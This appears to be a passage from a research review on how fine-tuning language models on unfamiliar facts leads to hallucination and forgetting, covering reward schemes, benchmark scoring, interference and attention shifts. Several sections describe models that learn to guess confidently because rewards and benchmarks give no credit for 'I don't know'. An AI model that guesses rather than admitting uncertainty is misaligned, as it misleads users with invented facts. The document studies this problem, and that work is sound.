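A model that knows nothing about a four-option question has a one-in-four chance of guessing right, so a guess earns on average

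0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × (−3) = −1.75

On average, choosing a random letter scores better than abstaining under the first scheme, where abstaining scores −3, and worse under the second, where it scores 0. As questions became less familiar, models trained under the first scheme guessed more and those trained under the second abstained more.

The same calculation shows how sure a model should be before it answers. If it has a probability p of being right, answering earns 2p − 3(1 − p), or 5p − 3, on average. When abstaining earns 0, answering is better only if p is above 0.6, but when abstaining earns −3, answering is better for any p above zero. Even an answer with a 1% chance of being right earns −2.95 on average, which is better than −3. This explains why the models also guessed on TriviaQA, where a blind guess is nearly always wrong.

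Reinforcement learning therefore does not prevent guessing unless the reward makes abstaining worthwhile. The model must also already abstain sometimes, because training cannot reward a response that the model never produces. Goldberg had foreseen this problem. Kang and colleagues avoided it by first using supervised fine-tuning to make their models abstain about half the time on MMLU and 40% of the time on TriviaQA.

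The pattern also appeared in reward models, which score answers during reinforcement learning when checking them by hand would take too long. Kang and colleagues trained such models to judge whether an answer was correct. A model approved unfamiliar answers, whether or not they were true, if all the unfamiliar examples in its training were correct answers, and rejected them if all those examples were incorrect.

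Scores that are too high do more harm than scores that are too low, because they reward a model for inventing things. Kang and colleagues therefore built a "conservative" reward model by training it on text written by Llama 2 7B. Llama got many facts wrong when it wrote about unfamiliar subjects, so the reward model learned to give low scores to text about them. To compare it with a standard reward model trained on text from OpenAI's GPT-3.5, they used each one to train Llama 2 7B to write short biographies and plot summaries. An automated checker then counted the true and false claims in the biographies and summaries.

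| Training of Llama 2 7B | True facts in biographies | True facts in plot summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 47% | 45% |
| Then reinforcement learning, standard reward model | 53% | 54% |
| Then reinforcement learning, conservative reward model | 64% | 80% |

The model trained with the conservative reward produced far fewer false facts than the one trained with the standard reward, and about as many true ones. When asked about *Sam and Friends*, an early puppet show, the model with only supervised training described a small, yellow, furry dog and its owner, a boy called Jimmy. The model trained with the conservative reward correctly said that the show featured puppets but wrongly called it a series of short films.

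### Did fine-tuning create the habit?

These experiments are good evidence that unfamiliar fine-tuning examples determine how a model responds to unfamiliar questions. They are weaker evidence that fine-tuning causes the guessing, because Kang and colleagues compared fine-tuned models with each other, not with the base model.

Kalai and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect a model to guess even before fine-tuning. They use the model as a classifier that labels a statement valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. They prove that the model's rate of false statements is at least twice the classifier's error rate, apart from small corrections that depend on how well calibrated the model is and how far wrong answers outnumber right ones. The classifier can't reliably tell correct birthdays from incorrect ones if they weren't in the training data, because no pattern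 links a name to a date. A base model that reproduces the overall distribution of its training text will therefore state false birthdays, even if the text contained no errors.

The number of birthdays a base model gets wrong depends on how many appeared only once in training. If 20% of them appeared only once, we should expect the model to get at least about 20% of all birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to an estimate by Alan Turing. If a fifth of the items in a sample appeared only once, about a fifth of further draws should be items not in the sample.

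Saying that fine-tuning "teaches a model to guess" is a slight exaggeration, because a base model already guesses. Fine-tuning on unknown facts reinforces the guessing and shapes the guesses to fit the new data. The phrase is more accurate for a chat model that had learned to decline some questions, like the one in the sprayer example.

### Tests that give no credit for "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues also argue that models still guess, despite developers' efforts to stop them, in large part because of how the field scores models. In *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, their notes on one of Kalai's lectures, Horokh and Rizzo (2026) attribute the origin of hallucinations to pretraining and their persistence to the incentives in evaluation.

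Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for anything else, so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". A model that always guesses will therefore outscore one with the same knowledge that abstains when uncertain, and developers who choose or train models by their scores will end up with ones that guess more.

This scoring is equivalent to the first reward scheme in Kang and colleagues' experiment, because adding 3 to each reward and dividing by 5 turns +2, −3 and −3 into 1, 0 and 0. Their reinforcement learning result is therefore a small demonstration of what Kalai and colleagues expect when a model is trained on the rewards that benchmarks use.

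But their claim is about scoring, whereas Gao, Schulman and Goldberg's is about the contents of the fine-tuning data, and either could be true without the other. If the sprayer firm removed every unknown fact from its data but chose among several trained models by accuracy alone, it would still tend to pick one that guesses. A model trained on the full catalogue could also learn to invent tank sizes from the data, even if the firm never ran a benchmark.

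The remedy that follows from the argument about data is for developers to match the targets to what the model knows. Kalai and colleagues instead want existing benchmarks to change their scoring and to state in each question how confident the model should be before it answers. If the stated threshold is t, a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. A wrong answer therefore loses 9 points at a threshold of 0.9 and 1.5 points at a threshold of 0.6, which is the same ratio of penalty to gain as in Kang and colleagues' second scheme.

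Kalai and colleagues show that common benchmarks favour guessing, but they don't measure how much of the guessing in current models comes from this incentive and how much from the fine-tuning data. Santosh Vempala, a co-author, called the work "entirely theoretical" in a talk.

### Facts that the model used to know

The main objection to the behavioural account is that a habit of guessing does not by itself explain why a model loses facts. After long training on Unknown facts alone, PaLM 2-S got many HighlyKnown questions wrong. Kang and colleagues hypothesise that a model falls back on a blind guess when a question is unfamiliar, which implies that PaLM 2-S should still have got those questions right.

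The timing doesn't fit this view well either. A model can lower its loss by guessing blindly before it has learned individual answers, so it should learn to guess fairly early in training. But PaLM 2-S lost most of its accuracy late in training, as it memorised individual Unknown answers, a kind of learning that Goldberg thought harmless.

A possible extension of the account is that the model also learns to guess when it does know the answer. Training only on Unknown facts never rewards the model for recalling anything, so it might recall less. This would explain why PaLM 2-S forgot so much less when its training data included known facts. However, the models that Kaplan and colleagues trained forgot firmly known facts even though half of their training examples were facts of that kind, which should have continued to reward recall.

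A better reply is that the behavioural account is chiefly about fabrication, which occurs when a model answers questions whose answers it never learned. Schulman's example was a film the model had no information about, and Kang and colleagues measured false answers to unfamiliar questions, whereas Gekhman, Kaplan and their colleagues measured factual forgetting. The account can be right about fabrication even if it doesn't explain forgetting.

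The same distinction limits the evidence against the account. Kaplan and colleagues found that learning facts about random identifiers causes almost no forgetting, even though it gives the model as much practice at answering without knowledge as realistic names do. This is a good reason to doubt that guessing causes factual forgetting. But the model could already answer all their held-out questions, so the test could not detect an increase in fabrication. A model trained on random identifiers might well have become more likely to invent a tank size for the Corvane 900.

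## The view that new facts interfere with stored ones

If guessing does not explain why models forget what they knew, the new facts may be interfering with stored ones. A neural network keeps all its facts in the same weights, so changing the weights to store one fact can disturb others. Researchers have studied this problem, called catastrophic forgetting, since the 1980s. Kaplan and colleagues argue that the errors Gekhman and colleagues found are an example of it, and that a new fact mostly interferes with stored facts about similar things.

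### Accuracy falls as the model learns the new facts

Kaplan and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B on 8,000 facts that it could already recall reliably and 8,000 that it could not recall. The facts came from EntityQuestions and covered four relations, such as the country a place is in or the language of a creative work. The test used other facts about the same relations, all of which the base model could recall reliably, so wrong answers after training were factual forgetting.

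In the first one or two epochs, the model learned the answer format, and its accuracy on the held-out facts peaked at 93%. Accuracy then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts, and levelled off once it had learned nearly all of them. When the researchers left the unknown facts out of the training data, held-out accuracy stayed high and ended at 96%. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B showed the same pattern, and their final held-out accuracy was 11 to 12 points lower with the unknown facts than without them.

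As in Gekhman and colleagues' experiment, the 1.5B model's accuracy fell more on questions it had answered less reliably before fine-tuning. On MaybeKnown questions, accuracy fell from about 64% to 43%.

Some of the losses came from training on known facts. Accuracy on WeaklyKnown questions was 15–17% before training. It fell to 4–5% after training on firmly known facts alone, but only to about 14% when the training data also included unknown facts. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that training only on firmly known facts makes weakly known ones harder to recall.

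### Invented towns and random identifiers

Kaplan and colleagues compared three explanations for why the model forgets. If training teaches a general habit of guessing, new facts should do similar damage whatever they are about. If the model is running out of storage, the damage should depend on the number of new facts. If new facts interfere with similar ones, the damage should depend on what the new facts are about.

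They then invented places and assigned each one a real country at random. Every training question about them had the form "Which country is X located in?" In one condition, X was a name made by splitting real place names into tokens and recombining them, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena. In the other, X was a random identifier such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The number of invented places ranged from a thousand to a million.

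The model learned all the new facts in both conditions, so unequal learning can't explain any difference in forgetting. With a million name-like places, such as Bergadena, accuracy on the held-out facts fell 39 points from its peak. With random identifiers, it fell by 0 to 4 points at every size. Ten thousand facts about name-like places lowered accuracy by about 10 points, more than a million facts about identifiers did.

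Kaplan and colleagues repeated the million-fact experiment, replacing the real countries in the answers with invented country names or random labels. The type of answer made little difference. Forgetting was still 38 to 41 points when the places had name-like names and about 4 points when they had identifiers.

They also created two intermediate conditions by replacing one or two tokens in each name-like place with tokens from identifiers. Before fine-tuning, they used cosine similarity to measure how similar each kind of name was to real city names inside the base model. A model represents text as a long list of numbers at each layer, and cosine similarity measures how closely two such lists point in the same direction. It is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

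| Kind of name | Similarity to real cities before training | Forgetting after 10,000 new facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Recombined name, two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Recombined name, one token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Recombined name | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

Forgetting rose with similarity at each step. The researchers measured similarity before fine-tuning, so fine-tuning cannot have produced it. There are only four conditions, but they make it less likely that the result depends on a peculiarity of random identifiers.

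### Whether the model ran out of room

Storage limits can cause forgetting in other circumstances. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) pretrained a model of 6 million parameters on 100 billion tokens, a very large amount of text for such a small model. When they trained it on Spanish, it could improve only by getting worse at English. A model of the same size with much less pretraining could improve at Spanish while keeping its English. Among models with the same pretraining loss, larger ones forgot less.

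The million invented places were probably not a severe test of storage. Marek and colleagues cite estimates that a language model can store 2 to 4 bits per parameter, which would be at least 3 billion bits for Qwen 2.5 1.5B. Picking one of about 200 countries takes log₂ 200, or 7.6 bits, so the answers for a million places come to about 8 million bits, less than 1% of that capacity.

Storage limits do not explain the difference between the two conditions. If the model was nearly full after pretraining, a million identifiers should have displaced about as many old facts as a million name-like places, and they did not. Storage limits may still matter for small, heavily trained models.

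### How far the stored names move

If learning about Bergadena disturbs what the model knows about Milan, the model's internal representation of Milan might change. Kaplan and colleagues looked for such changes in the middle layer of Qwen 2.5 1.5B, at the last token of each held-out name. They defined drift as 1 minus the cosine similarity between the representations before and during fine-tuning.

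Drift reached about 5% in the first epoch in every condition, as the model learned the answer format. Drift then stayed near 5% when the model trained on identifiers but rose to about 11% when the model trained on name-like places. It also stayed near 5% under self-distillation, which prevented most of the forgetting.

The extra drift therefore occurred only where there was substantial forgetting. We would expect this from interference, but it does not prove that the drift caused the wrong answers. Some other effect of training on name-like places could have caused both.

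### A simple model of memory

Kaplan and colleagues explain these results with an associative memory, a simple mathematical model that stores pairs and returns the second member when given the first. Each subject, such as Milan, has a key, which is the model's internal representation of it. Each possible answer, such as Italy, has a direction of its own. The memory is a single matrix W that adds up all the stored pairs:

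W = Σₓ u(answer to x) k(x)ᵀ

Here k(x) is the key of subject x and u is the direction of its answer. To answer a question about Milan, the memory multiplies W by Milan's key and compares the result with the direction of each country. This gives each country a score, and the memory returns the country with the highest one. The margin is the right answer's score minus the highest score among the other countries.

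Keys are not at right angles to each other, so a question about one subject also picks up a little of what the memory stores about others. The overlap of two keys measures how much, and for keys of length 1 it equals their cosine similarity. When the model learns that Bergadena is in Greece, the score of any country y for Milan changes by

η × ⟨u(y), u(Greece) − ū⟩ × overlap(Bergadena, Milan)

where η is the learning rate, the angle brackets are a dot product and ū is the average answer direction, weighted by the model's current prediction. The middle factor depends only on the answers. The overlap determines which stored facts feel the change.

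As a toy example with made-up numbers, suppose the model scores Italy 0.2 higher than Greece as the location of Milan, and each new fact raises Greece's score by 0.05 times the overlap. If the overlap is 0.7, each new fact adds 0.035. Five of them add 0.175, which leaves Italy ahead, but a sixth brings the total to 0.21, and the model then places Milan in Greece. If the overlap is 0.05, six new facts add only 0.015, and changing the answer would take more than 80.

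In the paper's model, the pushes do not all go the same way. The new places are in many countries, and learning about one can raise or lower the score of another, so the pushes partly cancel. Their total then behaves like a random walk, whose typical size grows with the square root of the number of steps. If the pushes in the toy example had random signs, their typical total would be

0.05 × √S

where S is the accumulated squared overlap, found by squaring the overlap of each new fact with Milan and adding the results. The typical total reaches the margin of 0.2 when S is 16. This takes about 33 new facts with an overlap of 0.7 and 6,400 with an overlap of 0.05.

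Kaplan and colleagues' formula for the risk of forgetting has the same form:

P(forget) ≈ g(m / (η√(S/d)))

Here m is the margin, d is the number of dimensions in a key, and g is a decreasing function. The risk therefore rises with the number of new facts, their overlap with the old fact and the learning rate, and falls with the margin. The margin's role would explain why the model lost more of the facts it had recalled only under some prompts.

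The formula relies on strong simplifications. It assumes that keys stay fixed during training, although the drift measurements show that they move. It also assumes that every new fact has a different answer and that none of these answers is the same as the old fact's, but the experiments repeatedly used the same countries. Kaplan and colleagues use the formula only to rank conditions by risk, not to estimate how much the model will forget.

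If we take the similarities in the table as overlaps, even the predicted ranking is wrong. A million identifiers with a similarity of 0.45 have an accumulated squared overlap of about 200,000, compared with about 5,000 for ten thousand recombined names with a similarity of 0.71. The identifiers should therefore have caused more forgetting, but they caused less, so part of the measured similarity must cause little forgetting.

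### Sudden collapse and slow erosion

An earlier experiment also found that new facts corrupt old ones, but with different timing. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained a small model of 44 million parameters on biographies of 64,000 fictional people, giving details such as birthplace and employer. They then fine-tuned it on biographies of new people. The model's performance on the original people collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. The collapse was worse with more new people, and mixing in old biographies helped only partly.

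Fine-tuning on people who had already appeared in the pretraining data did not cause this damage. In one test, the model recalled about half the attributes of people who had appeared rarely in pretraining, and fine-tuning on those people raised this to nearly 70%. The damage therefore seems to come from adding new people rather than from fine-tuning itself.

Zucchet and colleagues also looked for the part of the model responsible for the collapse. The model's attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones, hardly changed during fine-tuning. A much simpler network without attention, trained to match random keys with values, showed the same collapse. They concluded that new pairs mainly corrupt the associations stored in the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately.

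In Kaplan and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, accuracy fell only as the model learned the new facts. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) offer a way to reconcile the two results. They trained a small model on biographies of two groups of people, A and B. Group A's attributes came from one half of the list of possible answers, and group B's from the other. They then fine-tuned the model on new people whose attributes all came from B's half.

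Recall of B's facts was mostly unaffected at first, but recall of A's facts fell to 12%. As training continued on the new people alone, recall of A's facts partly recovered, then slowly declined again. The model cannot have relearned these facts, because they were not in the fine-tuning data. Even at the lowest point, it ranked the right answer above all others in A's half for 86% of A's facts. It still had most of the facts, but answers from the other half were scoring higher than the right ones.

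Palit and colleagues attribute the collapse to similarities among the questions. Questions about people's hometowns, for example, use similar wording, so their keys share a component. All the new answers were in B's half, so each update pushed this component towards that half, and the old facts moved with it. The model also rescales its representations to a fixed size, so as the shared component grows, the part that identifies the person shrinks.

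At first the large shared change helps with the new people, because the model's associations for them are wrong. Once the model has learned the right ones, the shared change interferes, and training reduces it again. The old facts then become accessible. Each old fact also undergoes smaller changes of its own, which build up and cause the slow decline. When the researchers subtracted the shared change from the scores of A's facts, the collapse disappeared and the slow decline remained.

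There was no collapse when the new answers came from both halves, because the shared pushes largely cancelled. Kaplan and colleagues' experiment was closer to this case, since the old and new places were in the same countries. Half of their baseline training set was known facts, which should also limit a shared shift. The forgetting they measured was therefore probably more like the slow decline.

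This may also explain why training on a million identifiers did so little harm. Much of their similarity to real cities could come from a component that nearly all subjects share, and updates along that component would mostly cancel when the new answers are spread over many countries. The harm would then depend on the overlap specific to particular names, which could be close to zero for random identifiers.

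### Lost access in larger models

Palit and colleagues also looked for a shared shift in OLMo 2 1B, a model that had learned its facts from ordinary text. They fine-tuned it either on invented people with random attributes or on real products whose manufacturers it had not learned. None of the new answers began with the same token as the answer for any old fact in the test.

Recall of the old facts fell in both cases, but it recovered only with the invented people. The researchers attribute this to the fact that the answer can't be guessed from an invented person's name, while a product's maker often can be guessed from the product, as a carmaker can from a car model. On this account, the shared shift remains useful for products, so training never reverses it. If they are right, the sprayer firm's loss could be the more persistent kind, because tank sizes may well be guessable from its product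 names.

The researchers then removed the strongest direction from the change in each weight matrix. This restored most of the lost facts in both cases, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. The edit also reduced recall of the new facts, but the recovery shows that many old facts were still stored in the model when it could no longer recall them.

O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, found signs of this interference in Qwen3-4B. They taught the model twenty invented facts one after another, such as that a metal called Zorvathine melts when it cools below −10 °C. When they taught each fact by repeating a single statement, the model answered only 1% of questions about the first nineteen facts correctly after learning the twentieth.

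For the facts on which the model failed every question, 225 of its 327 wrong answers contained material from a fact it had learned later. Yet the model still assigned the original statements of these facts a higher probability than it had before learning them. A median of 69% of the original gain in log-probability remained.

O'Neill and colleagues say this evidence of lost access is indirect, because a model may recognise a statement as likely without being able to recall it. Teaching each fact with 24 varied examples instead of a repeated statement raised accuracy on the earlier facts to 46%. Even then, the model's average score on a set of unrelated tasks fell from 81% to 62%, so some of the forgetting may have come from a general loss of ability.

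### New facts that surface in unrelated answers

Interference can also lead a model to use a new fact in contexts where it does not belong. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, call this priming. They wrote 1,320 short texts with the help of a language model and trained models on one text at a time, mixed with ordinary training data. Each text contained one of twelve keywords for colours, places, jobs or foods.

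One of the texts linked joy with the colour vermilion. After learning it, the model also gave vermilion as the colour of sand, polluted water and human skin, though it had previously been confident of other answers. The effect was much weaker on prompts about other themes, such as countries or jobs, as we would expect if interference depends on similarity.

Sun and colleagues measured priming by dividing the keyword's probability after training by its probability before training, and averaging this ratio over prompts on the same theme. The best predictor of priming was the probability that the model gave the keyword in the new text before training on that text. Priming was common when this probability was below about 1 in 1,000 and slight when it was higher. The pattern held in PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama models, and in PaLM 2 it appeared after the model had seen a text three times.

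Sun and colleagues found the relationship between surprise and priming within each group of 110 texts that shared a keyword, so it does not merely reflect the difference between rarer words like vermilion and more common ones like purple. Word rarity could matter because a ratio can be large simply when the original probability is tiny. Priming also fell when the researchers rewrote texts to make the keyword less surprising, which suggests that surprise helps cause priming.

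The associative-memory model explains only part of this. In that model, a new fact's direct effect on its answer is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the answer's current probability. This is 0.99 for a probability of 1 in 100 and 0.99999 for 1 in 100,000, so the first update is almost equally strong in both cases. Learning the less likely word may take more updates, and each one could disturb other answers. Priming did increase as PaLM 2 memorised the text, but Gemma and Llama did not show this link. Sun and colleagues say they do not yet understand the mechanism.

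### A habit of guessing about names

Kaplan and colleagues found that training on random identifiers caused almost no forgetting, and they count this as evidence against the view that fine-tuning teaches a model to guess. But a model could learn to guess only on inputs that look like the ones it trained on. After learning about Bergadena and thousands of similar places, it might guess whenever a question names what looks like a town, including Milan. After training on identifiers, it might guess only about identifiers, which the held-out questions did not contain. Guessing of this kind would also produce severe forgetting with name-like places and almost none with identifiers.

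The graded experiment does not rule this out, since a habit of guessing about towns could well grow stronger as the training names become more like town names. The drift results are also compatible with it, because a model that has learned to treat town names differently would presumably represent them differently.

The known facts in the baseline training set are some evidence against such a habit, because guessing about every familiar-looking name would have raised the training loss. The evidence is inconclusive because the model saw the same examples in every epoch, so it could have memorised their answers while still guessing about other names.

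Palit and colleagues' results suggest that the two views may partly describe the same process. The shared shift in OLMo 2 1B favoured the kinds of answer found in the new data, whatever the question, which resembles a habit of guessing. The shift also came from updates that changed many stored facts together, which is a form of interference. However, the old and new answers in that experiment were deliberately different, so we cannot assume that the same shift caused the forgetting in Kaplan and colleagues' models.

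The wrong answers could help distinguish the two explanations. If the model is guessing, its wrong answers for real towns should mostly follow how often each country appears in the training data. If similar names are interfering, a wrong answer for Milan should tend to be the country of the invented places whose keys are closest to Milan's. In the simplified network that Palit and colleagues studied, old facts did drift towards the answers of the new facts with the most similar keys. The forgetting scores for Bergadena and the identifiers record only how many answers were wrong, so they cannot show whether this happened in Qwen.

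## The view that the model stops attending to the subject, and how the three views compare

A habit of guessing can explain why a model misplaces Milan only if it overrides a fact the model has stored. The attention view describes one way this could happen. In the question "What is Vanessa Angel's occupation?", the name identifies one stored fact, while the other words only show what kind of answer to give. On this view, training on poorly known facts makes the model rely less on the name and more on the other words. It then gives a generic, plausible answer, such as "actor", even about people whose occupations it has stored.

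### How poorly known facts could weaken attention

Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024), in *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*, worked out the argument for a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, with a single layer. It reads one token for the subject and one for the relation, and gives each possible answer y a score:

score(y) = A × v(y, subject) + (1 − A) × v(y, relation)

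A is the share of attention that goes to the subject, and each v is the strength of the stored link between an answer and a token. Ghosal and colleagues use "the salience of a fact" to mean the link between its subject and the right answer.

In a toy example with made-up numbers, the relation token for occupations favours "actor" over "nurse" by 1, and the names of two nurses support only "nurse". The model gets a nurse right if A × salience is greater than 1 − A. For Florence Nightingale, with a salience of 9, A has to be above 10%. For a little-known nurse with a salience of 1.5, it has to be above 40%. If fine-tuning lowers A from 50% to 30%, the model still gets Nightingale right but calls the other nurse an actor. The weights still link that nurse to the right answer, but the model no longer retrieves it.

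Fine-tuning changes A according to which token helps more to produce the target. Ghosal and colleagues define the relevance of a token as how far its stored links push the output towards the target and away from the model's current prediction. Each update moves attention towards the subject in proportion to

relevance of the subject − relevance of the relation

This difference tends to be positive for a well-known fact and can be negative for a poorly known one. Every question about occupations contains the same relation token, so a negative update lowers attention to all names, including those absent from the training data. Training on well-known facts raises attention again. Ghosal and colleagues proved, under some assumptions, that salience grows with the number of times a fact appears in pretraining, so they used popularity to approximate salience.

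### Harm from true facts that are not new

Facts the model has already seen can also do this kind of damage. Ghosal and colleagues pretrained a small model on artificial facts, some far more frequent than others, and then fine-tuned it on either the most common or the rarest. All the facts were true and had appeared in pretraining, but training on the common ones gave about 10% better accuracy than training on the rare ones. The gap remained even when the model could state every fact in the format used in pretraining, and it narrowed with longer pretraining.

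They then ran a controlled test on questions from PopQA, a dataset about subjects of varying popularity. They took questions about countries, sports and occupations whose answers were the USA, soccer and actor, and split them by the popularity of the subject. Vanessa Angel was in the popular half and Edwin Wallock, another actor, was in the unpopular half. Both halves covered the same relations and three answers. The test questions had other answers, so a model that had only learned to answer "actor" would get every question about occupations wrong. Accuracy was 44.5% after training on the popular half and 37.4% after training on the unpopular half.

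The details fit the theory fairly well. In Llama 2 7B, attention to the subject was lower after training on the unpopular half, except in the first few layers. Training on either half gave similar accuracy on the most popular fifth of the test questions. Accuracy differed on less popular questions, where low salience should make answers easier to override.

Ghosal and colleagues found a 5–10% loss from training on lesser-known facts in ordinary datasets. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B on the better-known and lesser-known halves of PopQA, EntityQuestions and the history questions in MMLU, and compared the results. They chose the learning rate, regularisation and stopping point separately for each training set, so overlong training probably doesn't explain the loss. Training on a random half worked almost as well as training on the better-known half, which suggests that some well-known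 facts can offset the harm from obscure ones.

The theory is less able to explain which known facts make the best training examples. If salience were all that mattered, the most firmly known facts should work best, but Gekhman and colleagues got their best results from facts that the model recalled only some of the time. The popular halves probably contained many such facts, so the measurements need not conflict, but the one-layer argument doesn't explain why these facts would work better than firmly known ones.

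### Four facts about 3,000 fictional people

Dang, Hu and colleagues tested the attention view in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, which came out in 2025 and appeared at a computational linguistics conference in 2026. They controlled which facts the model had already seen. Their dataset, Biography-Reasoning, gives each of 3,000 fictional people a birth year, death year, university and major, such as dentistry for Darreus Hsiao.

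The researchers first continued pretraining Qwen 2.5 1.5B on biographies of 2,000 of these people, each in 5 to 50 wordings. They used 1,000 of them as known people in fine-tuning and kept the other 1,000 for testing. Facts about the 1,000 people left out of this pretraining were certainly new to the model, whereas the Unknown facts in EntityQuestions may not be.

A baseline model was trained for three epochs on questions about known people only. For each of four other models, the training questions about one type of fact were all about unknown people, while those about the other three types were still about known people. The table gives accuracy on questions about people reserved for testing and on real questions from EntityQuestions, where the baseline scored 19.9%.

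| Type of fact made unknown | Baseline on that type | New model on that type | New model on EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birth year | 54.9 | 25.2 | 17.9 |
| Death year | 65.0 | 32.2 | 16.8 |
| Major | 51.9 | 24.4 | 16.5 |
| University | 44.2 | 17.9 | 14.3 |

Accuracy on the affected type fell by more than half in every case. On the other three types it fell by only about 1.5 points on average, presumably because the training data still contained known examples of them. It contained no known examples of the EntityQuestions facts, and accuracy on those fell by 2 to 5.6 points. The pattern was the same when Dang and colleagues trained on real facts from EntityQuestions, though accuracy on the affected type fell less, by 37% relative to the baseline.

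Larger models also showed a loss on the affected type, of 81% for Qwen3 8B and 74% for Qwen 2.5 32B, even with a single epoch of training. Dang and colleagues used a lower learning rate for these two models, so the figures don't show how the loss changes with model size.

Some of these losses could come from a lack of training in recall rather than from forgotten facts, because the comparison is between two fine-tuned models. For example, the baseline was fine-tuned to recall birth years, while the other model's fine-tuning data contained no birth years it could recall.

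The timing also differs from Kaplan and colleagues' results, in which accuracy fell as the model learned the unknown facts. Dang and colleagues' model had learned about half of the unknown facts after 3 epochs and over 95% after 20, yet the loss on the affected type was 52% after 1 epoch and 49% after 20. The damage was complete before the model had stored most of the new facts, so it is hard to attribute to storing them. A habit of guessing, weaker attention to names, or missing practice would each fit this timing better.

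### A small type with no known facts

Dang and colleagues next varied the share of unknown facts within one type from 5% to 100%. They kept the rest of that type in the training data as known facts in the KeepKnown condition and deleted it in the RemoveKnown condition. With 1,000 questions about majors, for example, the 5% setting gives 50 unknown majors and 950 known ones under KeepKnown, but only the 50 unknown ones under RemoveKnown.

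Under KeepKnown, accuracy declined slowly, then dropped sharply once unknown facts dominated the type. Under RemoveKnown, it was already low at the smallest shares. Fifty unknown facts therefore did much more harm on their own than among 950 known facts of the same type, although they were a small part of the whole training set in both cases. A developer who checks only the overall share of unknown facts could miss this.

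The attention view explains the contrast well, since known majors reward the model for using the name in questions about majors. But RemoveKnown also removes nearly all the useful practice with these questions. Training a model on only the other three types would show how much of the loss comes from the missing practice, and neither condition does this.

The sprayer firm's data look a lot like RemoveKnown, because the model knows almost none of the tank sizes. If only known facts of the same type helped, the firm could not fix this by adding known facts about capitals. Dang and colleagues' results with another method, KnownPatch, are more encouraging on this point.

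### Known facts at the end of training

Dang and colleagues measured how much the model attended to the person's name just before it produced the first token of the fact. They averaged this over layers 12 to 24 of the model's 28, where attention to names was strongest. As the share of unknown facts in a type rose, attention to the name fell along with accuracy, and both fell faster under RemoveKnown. Training on known facts raised attention to names.

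This led them to KnownPatch, which adds a small number of known facts in the last stage of training. They tested it in a worst case, where all the earlier training examples were unknown. Known examples made up 5%, 10% or 20% of the total. For comparison, they trained a control model on the same examples in shuffled order.

With 20% known facts at the end of training, the model was nearly as accurate on the fictional people as one trained only on known facts, and slightly more accurate on EntityQuestions. Even 5% at the end worked substantially better than shuffling in the same facts, so the order of training matters as well as the mixture. Attention to names also rose.

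KnownPatch also helped with types of fact that the added examples did not cover. If the late examples had only refreshed the model's recall of majors, they should not have helped much with universities. Dang and colleagues take this as evidence that the examples restore a general way of reading questions. Known facts of other kinds might therefore help the sprayer firm after all. But the test measured recall of old facts, and the firm would also need to know how many of its new tank sizes the model still recalls after the last stage.

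### Spread through shared wording

If a model learns to rely on the words around the name, the harm should spread to other questions that use those words. Dang and colleagues tested this with twelve reasoning tasks, such as deciding whether a birth year is odd. They trained the model on one task at a time with unknown people, then tested it on rewritten versions of that task.

| Test question | Example | Tokens shared with the original | Loss of accuracy |
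|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | Is the number of Hakam Cheng's birth year an odd number? | 100% | 25.6% |
| Similar wording, same meaning | Is Hakam Cheng's birth year an odd number? | 97% | 18.8% |
| Similar wording, different meaning | Is the number of Hakam Cheng's birth year an even number? | 89% | 16.6% |
| Different wording, same meaning | Can his year of birth be classed among the odd values? (shortened) | 62% | 6.7% |
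| Different wording and meaning | A question about the gap between two birth years | 52% | 5.9% |

The loss followed the wording much more closely than the meaning. This could explain an odd earlier result, in which training on unknown facts in a reasoning task hurt performance on short factual questions more than on other reasoning tasks about the same attribute. The short questions shared more tokens with the training task.

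However, "different meaning" is a weak contrast here, because asking whether a birth year is even requires the same fact as asking whether it is odd. The experiment separates a question's wording from its task, but it provides little evidence about whether learning one kind of fact harms knowledge of facts on a related subject.

### What attention weights can show

Lower attention to a name and a wrong answer often occur together, but this doesn't show that one causes the other. Training could change the model's stored associations in ways that lower both attention and accuracy. An attention weight also measures only how much one position draws on another, not what information passes between them, and a position with a small weight can still supply all the information the model needs. After 20 epochs, Dang and colleagues' model could recall the facts about the unknown people, so it must still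 have been using their names.

To test whether attention shifts cause the errors, they added a penalty for changing the outputs of the attention layers during fine-tuning. This greatly reduced the loss of accuracy on the affected type and on EntityQuestions, and they conclude that attention shifts contribute to the errors. But on EntityQuestions, attention to names fell further with the penalty than without it, even as accuracy recovered, so low attention to the name cannot fully explain the wrong answers on those questions. The penalty also isn't specific to attention weights. An attention layer's output depends on the layers below it, so penalizing changes to that output also limits many other changes, including those that might cause interference.

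Kaplan and colleagues' results create a further difficulty. When they froze the attention layers of Qwen 2.5 1.5B and trained only the feed-forward layers, held-out accuracy ended at 78.2%, nearly the same as the 78.0% they got from training the whole model. The one-layer theory attributes the harm to updates to the attention weights, but here the harm occurred without those updates. Attention could still have shifted because its inputs changed, but that shift would have resulted from changes to the feed-forward layers.

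Raising attention doesn't reliably fix errors in other settings either. *Attention at Rest Stays at Rest* (2026) increased attention to the image in LLaVA-1.5, a model that answers questions about pictures. This helped the model identify objects but did not consistently help it identify how they were related.

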